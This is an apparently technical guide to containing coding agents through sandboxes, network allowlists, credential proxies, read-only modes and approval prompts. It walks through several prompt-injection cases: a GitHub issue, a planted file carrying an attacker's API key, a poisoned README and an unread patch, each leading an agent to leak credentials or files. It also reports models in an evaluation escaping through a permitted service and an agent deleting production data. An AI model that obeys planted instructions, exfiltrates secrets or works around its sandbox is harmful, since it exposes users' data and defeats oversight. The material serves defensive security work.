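The figure of 18 attacks stopped out of 74 understates the value of command sandboxes, because 21 of the attacks were beyond what a sandbox around commands can prevent. In those 21, the agent's own process acted directly, or the target was the approval mechanism or the protocol for requests. All 21 succeeded. The sandbox and allowlist together stopped 18 of the other 53, or about a third. Commey also modelled the sandbox on deployed products without copying any one of them, and his version had no protected folders inside the workspace. Codex's rules for `.git` and `.codex` might have stopped a few more attacks.

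All eight attacks that relied on deferred effects succeeded against the sandbox, because the harmful code ran later, outside it. These results are harder to dismiss, and they are the best evidence so far for NVIDIA's mandatory control on configuration files and for keeping the agent's working copy away from the user's editor.

Commey traces many of the publicly reported flaws in coding agents to one mistake. A check approves a name, such as a path or the text of a command, and a later step turns that name into an object the check never examined. A familiar case is a symbolic link that leads out of a permitted folder. He proposes finding the actual object first, deciding whether the agent may use it, and confirming at the moment of use that it is still the same object.

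In his system, the agent's process runs in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to a trusted program called the broker. The agent can read its own project only through the broker. Any program the broker starts for the agent runs in a second sandbox, with rules the broker generates from the same policy. A person's approval of a request covers the exact object on the reviewer's screen, works once and expires after ten minutes. Both attacks that succeeded sent data to a permitted destination, which file rules cannot prevent.

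The comparison favours Commey's design somewhat, since he wrote both the attacks and the defence. He reports that he found and fixed eight flaws in his own system while building the test suite and reviewing his code. Seven were instances of the mistake the system was meant to prevent. The system also interferes with some legitimate work. It completed 43 of 46 simple operations but only four of seven longer workflows.

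A broker is also more software that a defender has to trust. Commey's has about 3,000 lines, excluding libraries. AWS's Strands Box similarly routes commands, Python code, tool servers and network traffic through separate checkpoints that consult a common policy. The checkpoints share a history, so a rule can forbid web requests after the agent has read a folder of customer data. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026), AWS's Marc Brooker acknowledges that this adds complex code in which a bug could let an action bypass the policy. If the user gives the agent direct access to files, its use of them skips the checkpoints and isn't recorded in the history. Anthropic's experience supports Brooker's caution. The hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp it uses have been dependable, and the part that failed was a network proxy it wrote itself.

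### When the sandbox does not start

All of this assumes the boundary is in place. If it is unavailable, GitLab's agent jobs run without it (they "fail open") unless a group's owners have required them to stop ("fail closed"). Owners should normally require this for unattended jobs, because nobody is likely to read the warning in the log before the agent has finished.

There is a case for logging a warning by default instead of enforcing the sandbox. If a company turned on strict enforcement everywhere, half its jobs might stop running because their machines don't allow namespaces, and someone under pressure might then switch the sandbox off altogether. The company could avoid this by first counting the jobs that log the warning, then repairing their machines, and then requiring the sandbox.

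A sandbox may enforce only some of its rules. Landlock has gained features over several kernel versions, and a program can request whichever ones the current kernel supports. The sample code in *Landlock-ing Linux* checks whether the kernel enforces all of the rules, some of them or none. It prints a message in each case but doesn't stop the program if the sandbox is missing. That may be reasonable for a web server that uses Landlock as an additional precaution, but a harness that depends on Landlock to contain an agent should exit unless the kernel enforces all of the rules.

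A defender can also test the boundary directly by attempting a write that ought to fail. The following lines would go at the start of a job, and the harness has to run them inside the sandbox:

```
if touch "$HOME/sandbox-probe" 2>/dev/null; then
    rm "$HOME/sandbox-probe"
    echo "Writes outside the workspace are possible. Stopping." >&2
    exit 1
fi
```

The defender should first check that the same `touch` command succeeds outside the sandbox, because if the account could never write to its home folder, the test would pass even without a sandbox.

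## Limiting network access and credentials

A sandbox can block a file write and still let a command connect to any host. File rules and network rules are separate settings, and a gap in one can undo the other. According to Anthropic, a compromised agent could send out the user's SSH keys if the network is open, or tamper with the system to regain network access if writes are unrestricted.

File rules cover only the local disk, so they don't control most of what an agent can do over a network connection. The agent can send data out, and it can bring in text with planted instructions or packages of third-party code. It can also change records on a remote service, as in the PocketOS deletion, without touching a local file. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which planted instructions cause a data leak. A user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, the text of the issue tells the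 agent to run a script, and the script sends the project's last commit message to a stranger's server.

### From an open network to none

| Setting | What it stops | What it breaks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Nothing | Nothing | Uploads, downloads and changes on any reachable service, including internal ones |
| Egress allowlist | Connections to unlisted hosts | Documentation and services nobody listed; programs that cannot use the proxy | Anything that a listed host lets a client do |
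| None | All connections made by commands | Package installs, online documentation, pushes, tests that call a remote service | Traffic from tools outside the sandbox, and the prompts that the harness sends to the model |

Vendors choose different defaults. Codex keeps the network off while the agent works. GitHub puts the cloud version of its Copilot agent behind a firewall with a recommended allowlist, citing the risk of leaking code and other sensitive information. Cursor lets users of its cloud agents allow all hosts, a default list plus their own entries, or only their own entries.

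Even a network access level of "none" may leave some routes open. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's cloud sessions, traffic to GitHub and to connectors bypasses the allowlist whichever level the user picks.

Codex cloud, which runs the agent on OpenAI's servers, also lets users limit the agent to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which by convention only read data. This limit would have stopped the leak in the GitHub example, because the script used a POST request, but it would not stop a GET request whose address contains the stolen text. It also blocks some harmless work, since Git normally sends a POST request over HTTPS even to download commits.

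### How a proxy enforces the list

Suppose Ana's agent runs `npm install` in Claude Code's sandbox on Linux, with only `registry.npmjs.org` on the allowlist. The command starts in a network namespace with no direct connection to the outside. According to Anthropic, its only way out is a local socket that leads to a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that makes connections on the command's behalf. Claude Code puts the proxy's location in environment variables such as `HTTPS_PROXY`. npm reads the variable and sends the proxy a request to connect to `registry.npmjs.org`. The proxy finds the name on the allowlist, looks up its address and connects. npm and the registry then encrypt their traffic, so the proxy relays data it cannot read.

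If npm starts a script and the script starts Python, both inherit the environment variables and the network namespace. A program that ignores the variables is still confined to the namespace, so its attempt to connect directly fails. Codex's first Windows sandbox relied only on the variables to limit network access.

The same mechanism breaks programs that don't use a proxy. Anthropic lists plain `ssh` and most database drivers as unable to connect, even to an allowed host. UDP traffic and `ping` also fail. On macOS, so does Git over SSH, and the user has to switch the project to HTTPS. The built-in `fetch` function of Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser, ignores the proxy variables by default. In an OpenAI forum thread called *Codex internet access not working*, users described tests that could not reach a host even though they had turned internet access on, and one reply pointed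 to the proxy variable.

These failures are easy to misread. A program that requests an unlisted host through the proxy may get a clear 403 refusal. If it ignores the proxy, it gets `Network is unreachable`, which looks like an outage, and adding the host to the list won't help.

Claude Code's `excludedCommands` setting can get around such problems, but it removes the whole sandbox from the commands it matches. If a user excludes `git push` to make it work over SSH, that command can contact any host. If a user excludes a script in the workspace, the agent can rewrite the script and run it with the user's full rights. For database queries, a narrow tool server outside the sandbox is usually better.

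The proxy approves a name, but the connection goes to an address, which allows the mistake that Commey found behind many agent flaws. A permitted name might resolve to a service on the user's machine, or to the special address where a cloud server can often fetch its credentials. Claude Code's proxy therefore refuses a name that resolves only to such local addresses. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a stricter rule for Codex, which also refuses names that resolve to addresses in a private network. But a domain's owner can change its address between the check and the connection. OpenAI says that Codex's check reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and recommends further controls at a lower layer for anyone who expects hostile domain records.

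An allowlist also has to be enforced. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and its allowlist does not limit the built-in web fetch tool. In the mode that skips permission prompts, the sandbox's proxy lets commands contact unlisted hosts unless the user or an administrator has locked the list, for example with `strictAllowlist`. Anyone running Claude Code unattended in that mode should lock the list first.

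### What a permitted domain permits

An allowlist that limits commands to trusted hosts can still let data be stolen through those hosts. Trusting a host usually means trusting the company that runs it, but the data goes to whichever customer's account is specified in the request, and that account could belong to an attacker.

An outside report about Claude Cowork showed Anthropic that an attacker can steal files through an allowed domain. Cowork's allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product needs Anthropic's API to work. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's API key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, but it now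 treats each entry as a grant of every function the agent can reach at that domain.

Let H be the set of permitted hosts and K the set of credentials that the agent can get hold of, including the option of presenting none. Let F(h, k) be the set of functions that host h performs for a client with credential k. The agent's remote reach is then

R = ⋃ F(h, k), over every h in H and every k in K

An allowlist shortens H and leaves K alone. In the Cowork case, the attacker enlarged K by putting a key in a file.

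Anthropic's fix controls K for this one host. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts requests to Anthropic's API and passes only those that carry the session token issued to that machine, so it rejects requests that use a key from a planted file. It also blocks headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch something for the agent. The proxy has to run inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer.

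Few defenders could do the same for every host on their list, because each service has different functions and checks identity differently. Anthropic has built something similar for GitHub in Claude Code's cloud sessions. Its proxy serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session, and it rejects branch deletions and tag pushes. It does not limit which branches the agent may update, so a team still needs branch protection on GitHub. The proxy also blocks all requests to one of GitHub's two main APIs, which breaks common commands such as `gh pr`.

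Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` permits access to anything users have put there, and that an agent could use such content to leak data. OpenAI says that finding the right domains can take trial and error, so Codex cloud has a preset called "Common dependencies". Willison counted 71 domains in it, including GitHub, GitLab, `google.com` and `azure.com`. Claude Code's default list for cloud sessions includes every address under `amazonaws.com`, where any customer of Amazon's cloud can store files. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* claims that researchers have demonstrated working leaks through Codex's preset. PromptArmor is a security firm with an interest in such findings, but the domains on the list make the claim plausible.

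Unless the proxy decrypts the traffic, it sees only the hostname that the program supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to name a permitted host and reach another one. Decrypting and inspecting the traffic gives a stronger guarantee, but requires installing the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs will accept it. Permitted services can also have flaws. OpenAI reports that in July 2026, models in an internal evaluation reached the internet through a package service they were allowed to use, then used credentials they found exposed online in an intrusion at Hugging Face.

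An allowlist blocks every server that an attacker could set up from scratch, and a short list leaves few services to misuse, but an allowlist is not safe in itself. OpenAI (2026) published an example from its own Codex configuration that allows two entries, Microsoft's login page and `*.openai.com`. It blocks the text-sharing site Pastebin outright, so no reviewer can approve a request to it. By Anthropic's reasoning, the wildcard still gives access to every function on any OpenAI subdomain.

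Claude Code can shorten the list of allowed hosts further. In its auto mode, where a second model reviews actions, Claude lists the hosts a command needs, and each approved host is reachable only for that command. For example, the package registry is reachable during `npm install` but not during the tests.

### Why the model was no defence in February 2026

In Anthropic's February exercise, a deceived employee passed the planted prompt to Claude, and the model's safeguards failed to stop the credentials from being sent out in 24 of 25 tries. The email containing the prompt looked like a colleague asking for a small favour, and Anthropic says that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. A model that learned to question every credential upload would raise many false alarms, because deployment scripts send credentials to services for good reasons.

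Anthropic concludes that only limits in the environment would have worked, with a file rule hiding the credentials folder and an egress control blocking the upload, regardless of anyone's intent.

Claude Code's sandbox would not necessarily have done either with its default settings. Commands can read credential files that nobody has listed as protected. When a command needs a new host in an ordinary interactive session, Claude Code asks the user, and an employee who has just pasted in the prompt would probably say yes. A locked allowlist blocks unlisted hosts without asking, which would have worked here unless the attacker had picked an address on the list. That is another reason to keep the list short.

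The prompt then became a hazard itself when staff shared it on Anthropic's internal Slack, which some of the company's agents read. After someone pointed this out, the team added a distinctive marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

### Credentials as permissions

A sandbox limits what a process can do on one machine, while a token's authority comes from the service that accepts it. A credential is therefore a permission in its own right, and a defender can limit it in several ways:

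| Method | What the agent holds | What it prevents | What remains possible | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the secret out | Nothing | Theft and misuse | Anything the service allows without a login | Work that needs the service |
| Inject it at a proxy | Nothing, or a placeholder | Theft | Misuse through the proxy | Decrypting traffic; some tools fail |
| Issue a short-lived, narrow token | A limited token | Use outside its scope or after it expires | Misuse within the scope; theft while it is valid | Defining the scope; renewing it in long jobs |
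| Use a read-only database account | A login that can only read | Changes to the data | Disclosure of whatever it can read | Tests and migrations that write |

The safest way to protect a secret is to keep it out of the agent's reach where the task allows it, but secrets tend to exist in several copies. Claude Code has no built-in list of credential files, so the user has to name each file and environment variable to withhold. Anthropic cautions that even a read-only copy of a code folder can expose credentials, and suggests copying only the source files the agent needs. OpenAI keeps the logins for Codex and its tool servers in the operating system's protected store.

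When an agent has to use a service, a proxy can add the credential after the request leaves the sandbox. In Claude Code's version, called masking, commands receive a placeholder, and the proxy replaces it with the real credential on requests to hosts the user has chosen. If the agent prints the placeholder or sends it to another host, the real credential is not exposed.

Masking needs a proxy that decrypts traffic, because the secret is inside the encrypted request. Client software for Amazon's cloud uses the secret to sign the contents of each request, so the proxy has to compute the signature again, which it cannot do for some streaming uploads. Claude Code can mask files only on Linux and in the Linux subsystem on Windows; on macOS, it blocks the file instead. A user can mask part of a file by giving a pattern that matches the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays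 readable by default on Linux, so Anthropic advises a stricter setting when the file might contain a secret that the pattern could miss.

A tool server outside the sandbox can do the same without decrypting anything. For example, the agent calls a Git tool to push, and the tool adds the login and contacts the code host. The tool's author also chooses which operations it offers and can leave out the dangerous ones.

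Injection protects the secret but does not limit what the agent does with it. If a proxy had held PocketOS's token and attached it to requests for Railway's API, the agent would never have seen the token, but the deletion would still have gone through. In Claude Code's cloud sessions, adding a secret can widen network access, because the session can then reach the secret's host regardless of the session's network level, with a few exceptions such as package registries.

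A token limited to the staging environment would have helped PocketOS, because it would have failed on the production volume. A short-lived token would not have helped, because the deletion took nine seconds. Expiry mainly limits what someone who steals a token can do with it later. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic gives each session a token with fewer rights than the user's, which the company can revoke without logging the user out. This makes it easier to cut off one agent, but someone first has to notice that it has gone wrong. Anthropic warns that the log of a leak may show only a successful, authorised request.

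For a database, the narrowest useful grant is often permission to read a few tables. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, an administrator of the car rental firm's bookings could set this up in two lines:

```
CREATE ROLE agent LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT ON bookings, cars TO agent;
```

PostgreSQL will then reject an attempt by this account to delete a booking, even if the agent has unrestricted execution on its own machine. The account can't read a separate table of customers either, unless another rule allows it. But there are gaps to check, such as stored functions that run with their owner's rights, which can still change data when a read-only account calls them. Most database drivers can't use the sandbox's proxy, so the agent usually sends its queries through a tool server outside the sandbox, where the account's rights may be the only firm limit on those queries.

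### Codex cloud's two phases

Installing a project's packages requires a network connection and sometimes a password for a private registry. Editing and testing the code often require neither. Codex cloud separates the two in time. OpenAI's *Cloud environments* gives the order:

1. Codex creates a container and copies in the chosen branch of the repository.
2. A set-up script installs packages and tools, with internet access and any secrets that the user has configured.
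3. Codex removes the secrets and applies the network setting for the agent, which is off by default.
4. The agent edits code and runs commands until it finishes, then shows its answer and the changed files.

With the defaults in place, a prompt injection during the fourth step cannot access configured secrets, and any commands it triggers have no network connection. But if the agent finds halfway through a task that it needs another package, someone has to change the set-up script or allow some network access.

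Codex removes only values stored as secrets. Ordinary environment variables last for the whole task, so a key stored as one stays readable. A key that the set-up script copies into a configuration file probably stays readable too, because files from the set-up remain in the container. Codex may also reuse the prepared container for up to 12 hours, and on business plans everyone with access to the environment shares that container.

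The set-up phase has the widest access, and it runs code specified in the repository. If an agent adds a dependency to a branch and a later task starts from that branch, the set-up script may install the new package while the network is on. A reviewer can catch this by reading changes to the dependency list before starting another task from the branch.

Claude Code's cloud sessions handle secrets in the opposite order from Codex. Anthropic runs the set-up script before connecting the proxy that adds secrets, so packages cannot use them during installation. Once Claude starts, the proxy attaches secrets to commands' requests to the listed services without exposing the secret values to the commands. In a new environment, the agent can also reach package registries and the other default domains. Codex's arrangement makes private package registries easier to use because the set-up script can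 log in to them. Claude Code's arrangement suits tasks that must call a live service, but the agent can then do whatever the secret's scope allows.

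## Read-only operation

The last step of the ladder removes the agent's write access, but "read-only" can describe three arrangements, each of which leaves different actions possible. In a planning mode, the harness withholds or blocks the tools that edit files. In a read-only sandbox, the kernel blocks writes from any command. With a query-only account, the agent can look up records on a remote service but can't change them.

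| Arrangement | Who enforces it | Do shell commands run? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning mode | The harness, with instructions to the model | Depends on the product | Whatever a permitted command or outside tool does |
| Read-only sandbox | The kernel | Yes, but their writes fail | Reading secrets; the network, if it is on; tools outside the sandbox |
| Query-only account | The remote service | Yes, the account does not affect them | The whole local machine; disclosure of the records it can read |

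An agent can be under any one of the three restrictions without the others. An agent in a planning mode may still have a database login that lets it delete tables, and an agent with a query-only login may still be able to overwrite the user's disk.

### Planning modes

In Claude Code's plan mode, Claude reads files, runs shell commands to explore the project and writes a plan. Anthropic says that edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan. Shell commands can still run, and the first of these cases that applies determines who reviews them:

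1. **An interactive terminal session has bypass permissions available.** Commands run without review, apart from a few that always prompt, and the block on edits doesn't apply.
2. **Auto mode is available.** A second model, the classifier, approves or rejects commands. This review is on by default.
3. **Auto mode is unavailable, or the user has turned the review off.** Claude Code runs commands from a built-in read-only set and asks the user about the others.

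A user who starts Claude Code with `--dangerously-skip-permissions` and then switches to plan mode is relying mostly on the model's instructions to prevent changes. Planning in auto mode also depends on judgement, because a classifier decides which actions to allow. By default, it lets Claude install dependencies that the project already declares and push to most branches of its repository. If the same defaults apply during planning, a planning session could change both the local disk and the remote repository.

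Claude Code's plan mode used to rely more on instructions to prevent edits. *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?* (2025), a blog post by a developer who inspected the implementation, reports that the editing tool stayed available, apparently because Claude used it to write the plan. Claude was repeatedly reminded to change nothing else, and the developer could find no other enforcement. Anthropic now says that plan mode blocks edits. It also applies plan mode to sub-agents, so Claude can't avoid the review by delegating the work.

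The restriction ends when the user approves the plan. One approval option switches the session to auto mode, and another has the user review each edit. If the user started the session with bypass permissions enabled, the first option switches to bypass permissions instead, so a single answer can take the agent from planning to running commands without prompts. For unattended work, Anthropic suggests approving only the tools that read and search files and using `dontAsk` mode, which blocks most calls that would otherwise prompt. Shell commands that Claude Code recognises as read-only still run.

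Other products set different limits. *What is Plan mode?* describes a planning mode in the coding agent Continue that removes the terminal and editing tools but keeps web fetches and every MCP tool. The agent therefore cannot run `ls` but could still close a ticket through an MCP server. Codex's planning instructions, as revised in *plan prompt (#9975)*, allow tests and builds that write caches, as long as they don't change files tracked by Git. The same tests might fail in Codex's read-only sandbox.

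### Codex's read-only sandbox

Claude Code's permissions act on tool calls, whereas a sandbox limits the processes those calls start (UT Austin, *Permissions and sandboxing*, lecture slides). Codex's read-only mode is a sandbox, so even a test runner's child processes can't write to the project.

With `on-request` approval, commands under the newer `:read-only` profile need approval only to go beyond the profile's limits. OpenAI describes the older `read-only` mode as requiring approval for every command. An approved request can take a command out of read-only operation, because OpenAI says that approved escalations are governed by their own controls and not by the profile. A user who wants a firm limit can therefore combine `read-only` with `never`, which rules out approvals. The approval options have changed since OpenAI's manuals of mid-2026. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), a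 third-party blog post, reports that Codex has retired the `untrusted` policy and suggests separate rules for individual commands, such as a prompt before every `git commit`.

### Query-only accounts

The service enforces the limits of a query-only account, so they hold whichever harness, sandbox or machine the agent uses. One example is the PostgreSQL login that could read only two tables. A GitHub workflow can also give its token the permission `contents: read`, which lets an agent read the repository but not push to it. In an example from GitHub, the token also has `copilot-requests: write`, so the agent can still run up a bill by calling a model on the organisation's Copilot plan.

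A planning mode for a database agent may look similar to a query-only account but give less protection. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes a data platform agent that is limited to read-only operations while it plans but can run statements that change tables in its normal mode. The harness enforces this limit, so switching modes removes it, whereas a query-only account would block those statements in either mode.

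### Work that survives and work that fails

Code review, search, explanation, planning and most log analysis don't require write access, so an agent can do them even in the strict sandbox. It can trace the callers of a function, compare an error message with the source, or search the project's history for the commit that introduced a bug. It can also write a complete patch in its reply.

In read-only mode, edits fail, as intended, but so do other commands that write files. `npm install` fails because it can't create the `node_modules` folder, and a build fails when the compiler tries to save its output. Commands that only check code may also write files. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* labels `cargo check` as read-only in its sample rules, but this command, which checks Rust code for errors, normally saves its results in the project's `target` folder.

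Tests are less predictable. pytest only prints a warning if it can't save its cache, but it stops if it can't find a writable folder for the temporary file where it captures test output by default. Sorting a very large log can also fail without a writable temporary folder, while `git status` still works because Git can skip refreshing its index. The agent may mistake any of these errors for a fault in the project, so its instructions should include a note that the disk is read-only.

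### A scratch folder

The usual compromise is a scratch folder, where commands may write during the session and which the harness deletes afterwards. Codex's profiles treat temporary folders as separate grants, so a user could add one to the read-only profile:

```
default_permissions = "inspect"

[permissions.inspect]
extends = ":read-only"

[permissions.inspect.filesystem]
":tmpdir" = "write"
```

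`:tmpdir` stands for the folder named by the `TMPDIR` environment variable, which the user can set to a new, empty folder for each session. That folder is enough for pytest's output and for large sorts. For a build, the harness can copy the whole project into the scratch folder, or use an overlay, as `try` does, and discard the upper layer. The agent can then reproduce a bug and test a fix without changing the user's files. Installing packages still requires a network connection or a local package store.

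An agent that can write only to a scratch folder still counts as read-only if the folder lies outside W(x), the state that the defender has decided to protect. On the ladder, scratch-folder access is a separate step between read-only and workspace-write.

`/tmp` is a poor choice for the agent's temporary files because other programs use it. OpenAI advises treating writes to shared folders as sensitive, since another tool or user may later run what the agent left there. Deleting the contents is also risky, and Claude Code's classifier by default blocks deletions from `/tmp` that use a wildcard instead of naming a path. A private folder avoids both problems. The harness should stop any process the agent left running before deleting the folder. It should also delete the folder after a crash.

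### A leak without a write

Suppose Ana gives an agent a read-only shell with an open network and asks it to explain why a deployment failed. The project's README contains a planted instruction. The agent follows it, reads a cloud key from a configuration file and leaks the key by requesting a web page whose address includes it. The sandbox would have blocked any write, but the leak required only reading a file and making a network request. The agent could also have used the key to delete something on the cloud service, as happened at PocketOS.

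A planning mode might have prevented this. Claude Code's classifier blocks commands that send sensitive data to outside services by default, but only if it recognises that the key is sensitive and the destination is an outside service. If the key had belonged to a read-only account, whoever obtained it could have read the company's records but not deleted them.

The reliable remedies are to block network access or make the key unreadable. Only making the key unreadable also keeps it out of the prompts sent to the model's provider.

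### A patch that nobody reads

In the second case, Ana's agent is read-only and offline. She asks it to fix a bug in `src/date.js` and applies its patch without reading it. The patch fixes the bug but also changes the project's test configuration, so the next `npm test` runs an extra script in Ana's own terminal.

The agent wrote no files; Ana's command applied the patch with her rights, outside the sandbox. The patch could even have altered `.codex`, which workspace-write protects from the agent. In the earlier notation, Ana added everything in the patch to A, the effects that a reviewer approves, without reviewing any of it. The read-only step stops deferred effects only if someone checks what leaves the session.

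OpenAI recommends reviewing Codex's suggestions like any other pull request, by reading the diff and running targeted tests. It also recommends working on a separate branch with no uncommitted changes, which makes a patch easier to undo. Ana could first check the list of changed files, where a test configuration file would stand out in a fix for a date function, and then apply the patch in a disposable clone. Approving a Claude Code plan unread is riskier in one respect, because Claude then starts work before the user has seen its edits.

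### Restrictions on reading

A read-only agent can leak only what it can read, so it also needs limits on reading. Under one of OpenAI's sample profiles for Codex, commands can read only the project and a minimal set of system files, cannot write any files, and can contact only OpenAI's API. This profile would have protected a key in Ana's home folder, but a key inside the project needs its own `deny` rule.

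When a rule matches a pattern, such as every `.env` file, Codex on Linux and Windows finds the matching files before the sandbox starts, and the user may have to set how many levels of folders it searches. A file below that level, or one that appears later, could stay readable, so an exact path is safer where the location is known. *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* also reports that before version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to a path when Codex couldn't evaluate the rule for it. Anyone who depends on a `deny` rule should use version 0.150.0 or later and test the rule by trying to read a harmless file it covers.

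Claude Code's `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories` setting prevents the file tools from reading anything outside the working folders, whatever the permission mode. It applies only to the file tools, so a script can still open outside files itself unless a sandbox blocks it.

### Hiding source code that the compiler needs

A `deny` rule in a sandbox hides a file from every program the agent starts, including any that need it. Roy (2026) describes this problem in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*. Roy's coding agent edits a program that simulates fluid flow, builds it and uses the compiler's error messages to correct its edits. Some of the source files contain unpublished or licensed models of materials and chemical reactions. The program doesn't build without these files, but if the agent reads them, their contents enter a transcript that leaves the machine.

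Under Roy's rule, the compiler may open the protected files, and the agent may receive the compiled program and the error messages but never the files themselves. Roy accepts that an error message can quote a line of a protected file, so the rule limits disclosure but does not fully prevent it.

None of the available controls can express the rule. The container distinguishes user accounts and mounted folders, the harness's permission rules match the text of a command or path, and the sandbox matches paths. The compiler runs under the agent's account as a child process of the agent's shell, so these controls can't distinguish the compiler's reads from the agent's. Every child process inherits the sandbox's restrictions, which prevents an exception for the compiler alone. A plain-language instruction file can state the full rule but can't enforce it.

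Roy listed 15 ways in which a protected file's contents could reach the model. The permission rules and the sandbox both covered two of these, only one of the two controls covered another eight, and neither covered the remaining five. Roy tested two of the 15 on decoy files and classified the others from the configuration, the vendor's documentation and the shell's known behaviour. The count is good evidence that the two controls have different gaps, but weak evidence of how often a file would leak.

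Roy's list of forbidden commands grew from 14 rules to 586 over five weeks, but the added rules did not close the gaps. The final revision added 30 rules but no new command names, because the list had blocked 15 commands from reading a protected folder but not a protected file elsewhere. Roy now generates the rules from one inventory of protected files, which prevents that mismatch.

Real enforcement would require a check whenever a program opens a file. The check would have to identify the program that will use the contents, and that program's children must not inherit its permission. The agent must not gain access merely by starting the compiler, a condition that no system Roy surveyed meets. Enforcement would also have to limit what the compiler prints. An administrator could use SELinux, a security system in the Linux kernel, to give the compiler rights that the agent lacks, but this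 would not control the compiler's output. Roy considers what an ordinary user can do, and such a user cannot load kernel policies.

An ordinary user can approximate the rule with a broker. The protected files belong to a second account, and the agent asks that account to build a particular revision of its code. The agent can't change the build instructions, and it receives a filtered reply. The filter then becomes the main safeguard. It can return error messages, which help the agent correct its edits but may include protected lines, or it can return only "passed" or "failed". Someone also has to maintain the build instructions by hand. Roy recommends a broker where the protected files are stable and separate from the code the agent edits.

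Roy has not adopted one and still runs the original arrangement, in which the compiler's output is a known gap. The compiled program also contains the models' numerical constants, no matter what the filter removes from the messages. Roy's analysis doesn't test any of these controls against a determined attacker. An agent that only reviews or explains code avoids the conflict because it doesn't have to build anything. The defender can give it a copy of the project that has never contained the protected files.

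## Approval of single commands

Few tasks fit one step of the ladder from start to finish. An agent may spend an hour editing code and then need a single download. Moving the session to a wider step would allow the download, but every later command would also have the extra access. The usual alternative is to seek approval when the current step blocks a command. The harness sends the command to a reviewer, who may let it run with wider rights. In the earlier notation, the reviewer adds effects to A and leaves E(s) unchanged.

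### One request through Codex

Suppose Ana's agent is fixing a bug in Codex's offline workspace-write mode, under the `on-request` policy, and needs a library that the project lacks.

1. The agent calls `npm install`. npm cannot reach the registry, and the harness returns the error to the model.
2. The model proposes the command again, this time with a request to run it outside the sandbox.
3. Codex checks its standing rules, which can allow or forbid particular commands.
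4. If no rule decides the matter, Codex pauses and shows Ana the request. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a setting that sends it to a second model instead.
5. If the reviewer agrees, the command runs with wider rights and the agent reads its output. If not, the agent has to find another way or stop.
6. The next command starts inside the sandbox again.

The command needed one network connection, but outside the sandbox it can also write wherever Ana can. A narrower approval would cover only the missing access. OpenAI's network policy for its own staff works this way for unfamiliar domains.

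The approval policy determines whether the fourth step happens at all:

| Policy | When Codex asks | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| `untrusted` (reportedly retired) | Before any command outside a known-safe set | Known-safe reads run |
| `on-request` | When a command needs to cross the sandbox boundary | Commands run inside the sandbox |
| `granular` | For the categories of request the user has chosen | Codex rejects requests in the other categories |
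| `never` | Never | Blocked commands stay blocked |

With `granular`, OpenAI lets a user keep prompts for leaving the sandbox, for example, while automatically rejecting those from MCP servers.

### Four assumptions behind human approval

Human approval protects Ana if she sees the request, pays attention to it and understands it, and if the command does what it appears to do.

Many approval requests never reach a person. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses prompts, and that 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 105 of 290 reported problems partly to user review. In 80 of those 105, the harness had approved the action automatically.

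A person who sees the request may still not understand it. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line. `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Showing more of the command doesn't always help. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be elsewhere. For example, a reviewer can't tell from a `git push` whether the agent copied a key into the project an hour earlier.

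Users tend to rate their understanding of what agents are doing highly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. In the survey, 73.0 per cent said they fully understood what agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none.

Of the 107 survey participants who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Some interviewees are also less attentive when the agent works in a sandbox. That is reasonable for commands that stay inside the sandbox, but Codex's prompts are often for commands that would reach outside it.

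The last assumption fails for the same reasons that automatic command checkers make errors, and Ana can't fix this by reading commands more carefully. For instance, the agent may have edited the project's scripts before she approves `npm test`, so she can't tell from the command alone what it will run.

### What an approval rate can show

Anthropic's telemetry showed users approving roughly 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its August 2026 post puts the figure at 97 per cent. Neither number proves carelessness. Let b be the share of requests that deserve a refusal, p the chance that a user approves a good request and q the chance that the user approves a bad one. The approval rate is

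(1 − b)p + bq

A perfect reviewer approves every acceptable request (p = 1) and no bad ones (q = 0), so its approval rate is 1 − b, where b is the share of requests that deserve refusal. If b is 1 per cent, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent of requests, and someone who never reads the prompts approves 100 per cent. We can therefore infer almost nothing from an approval rate of 93 or 97 per cent about q, which is the number that matters for safety. OpenAI's reviewing model approves about 99 per cent of the requests it receives, so a high approval rate need not be a sign of fatigue.

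Anthropic also notes that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. This shows that users engage with some dialogues, but a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single command does, including matters of taste.

To estimate q, a study needs requests known to be bad. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

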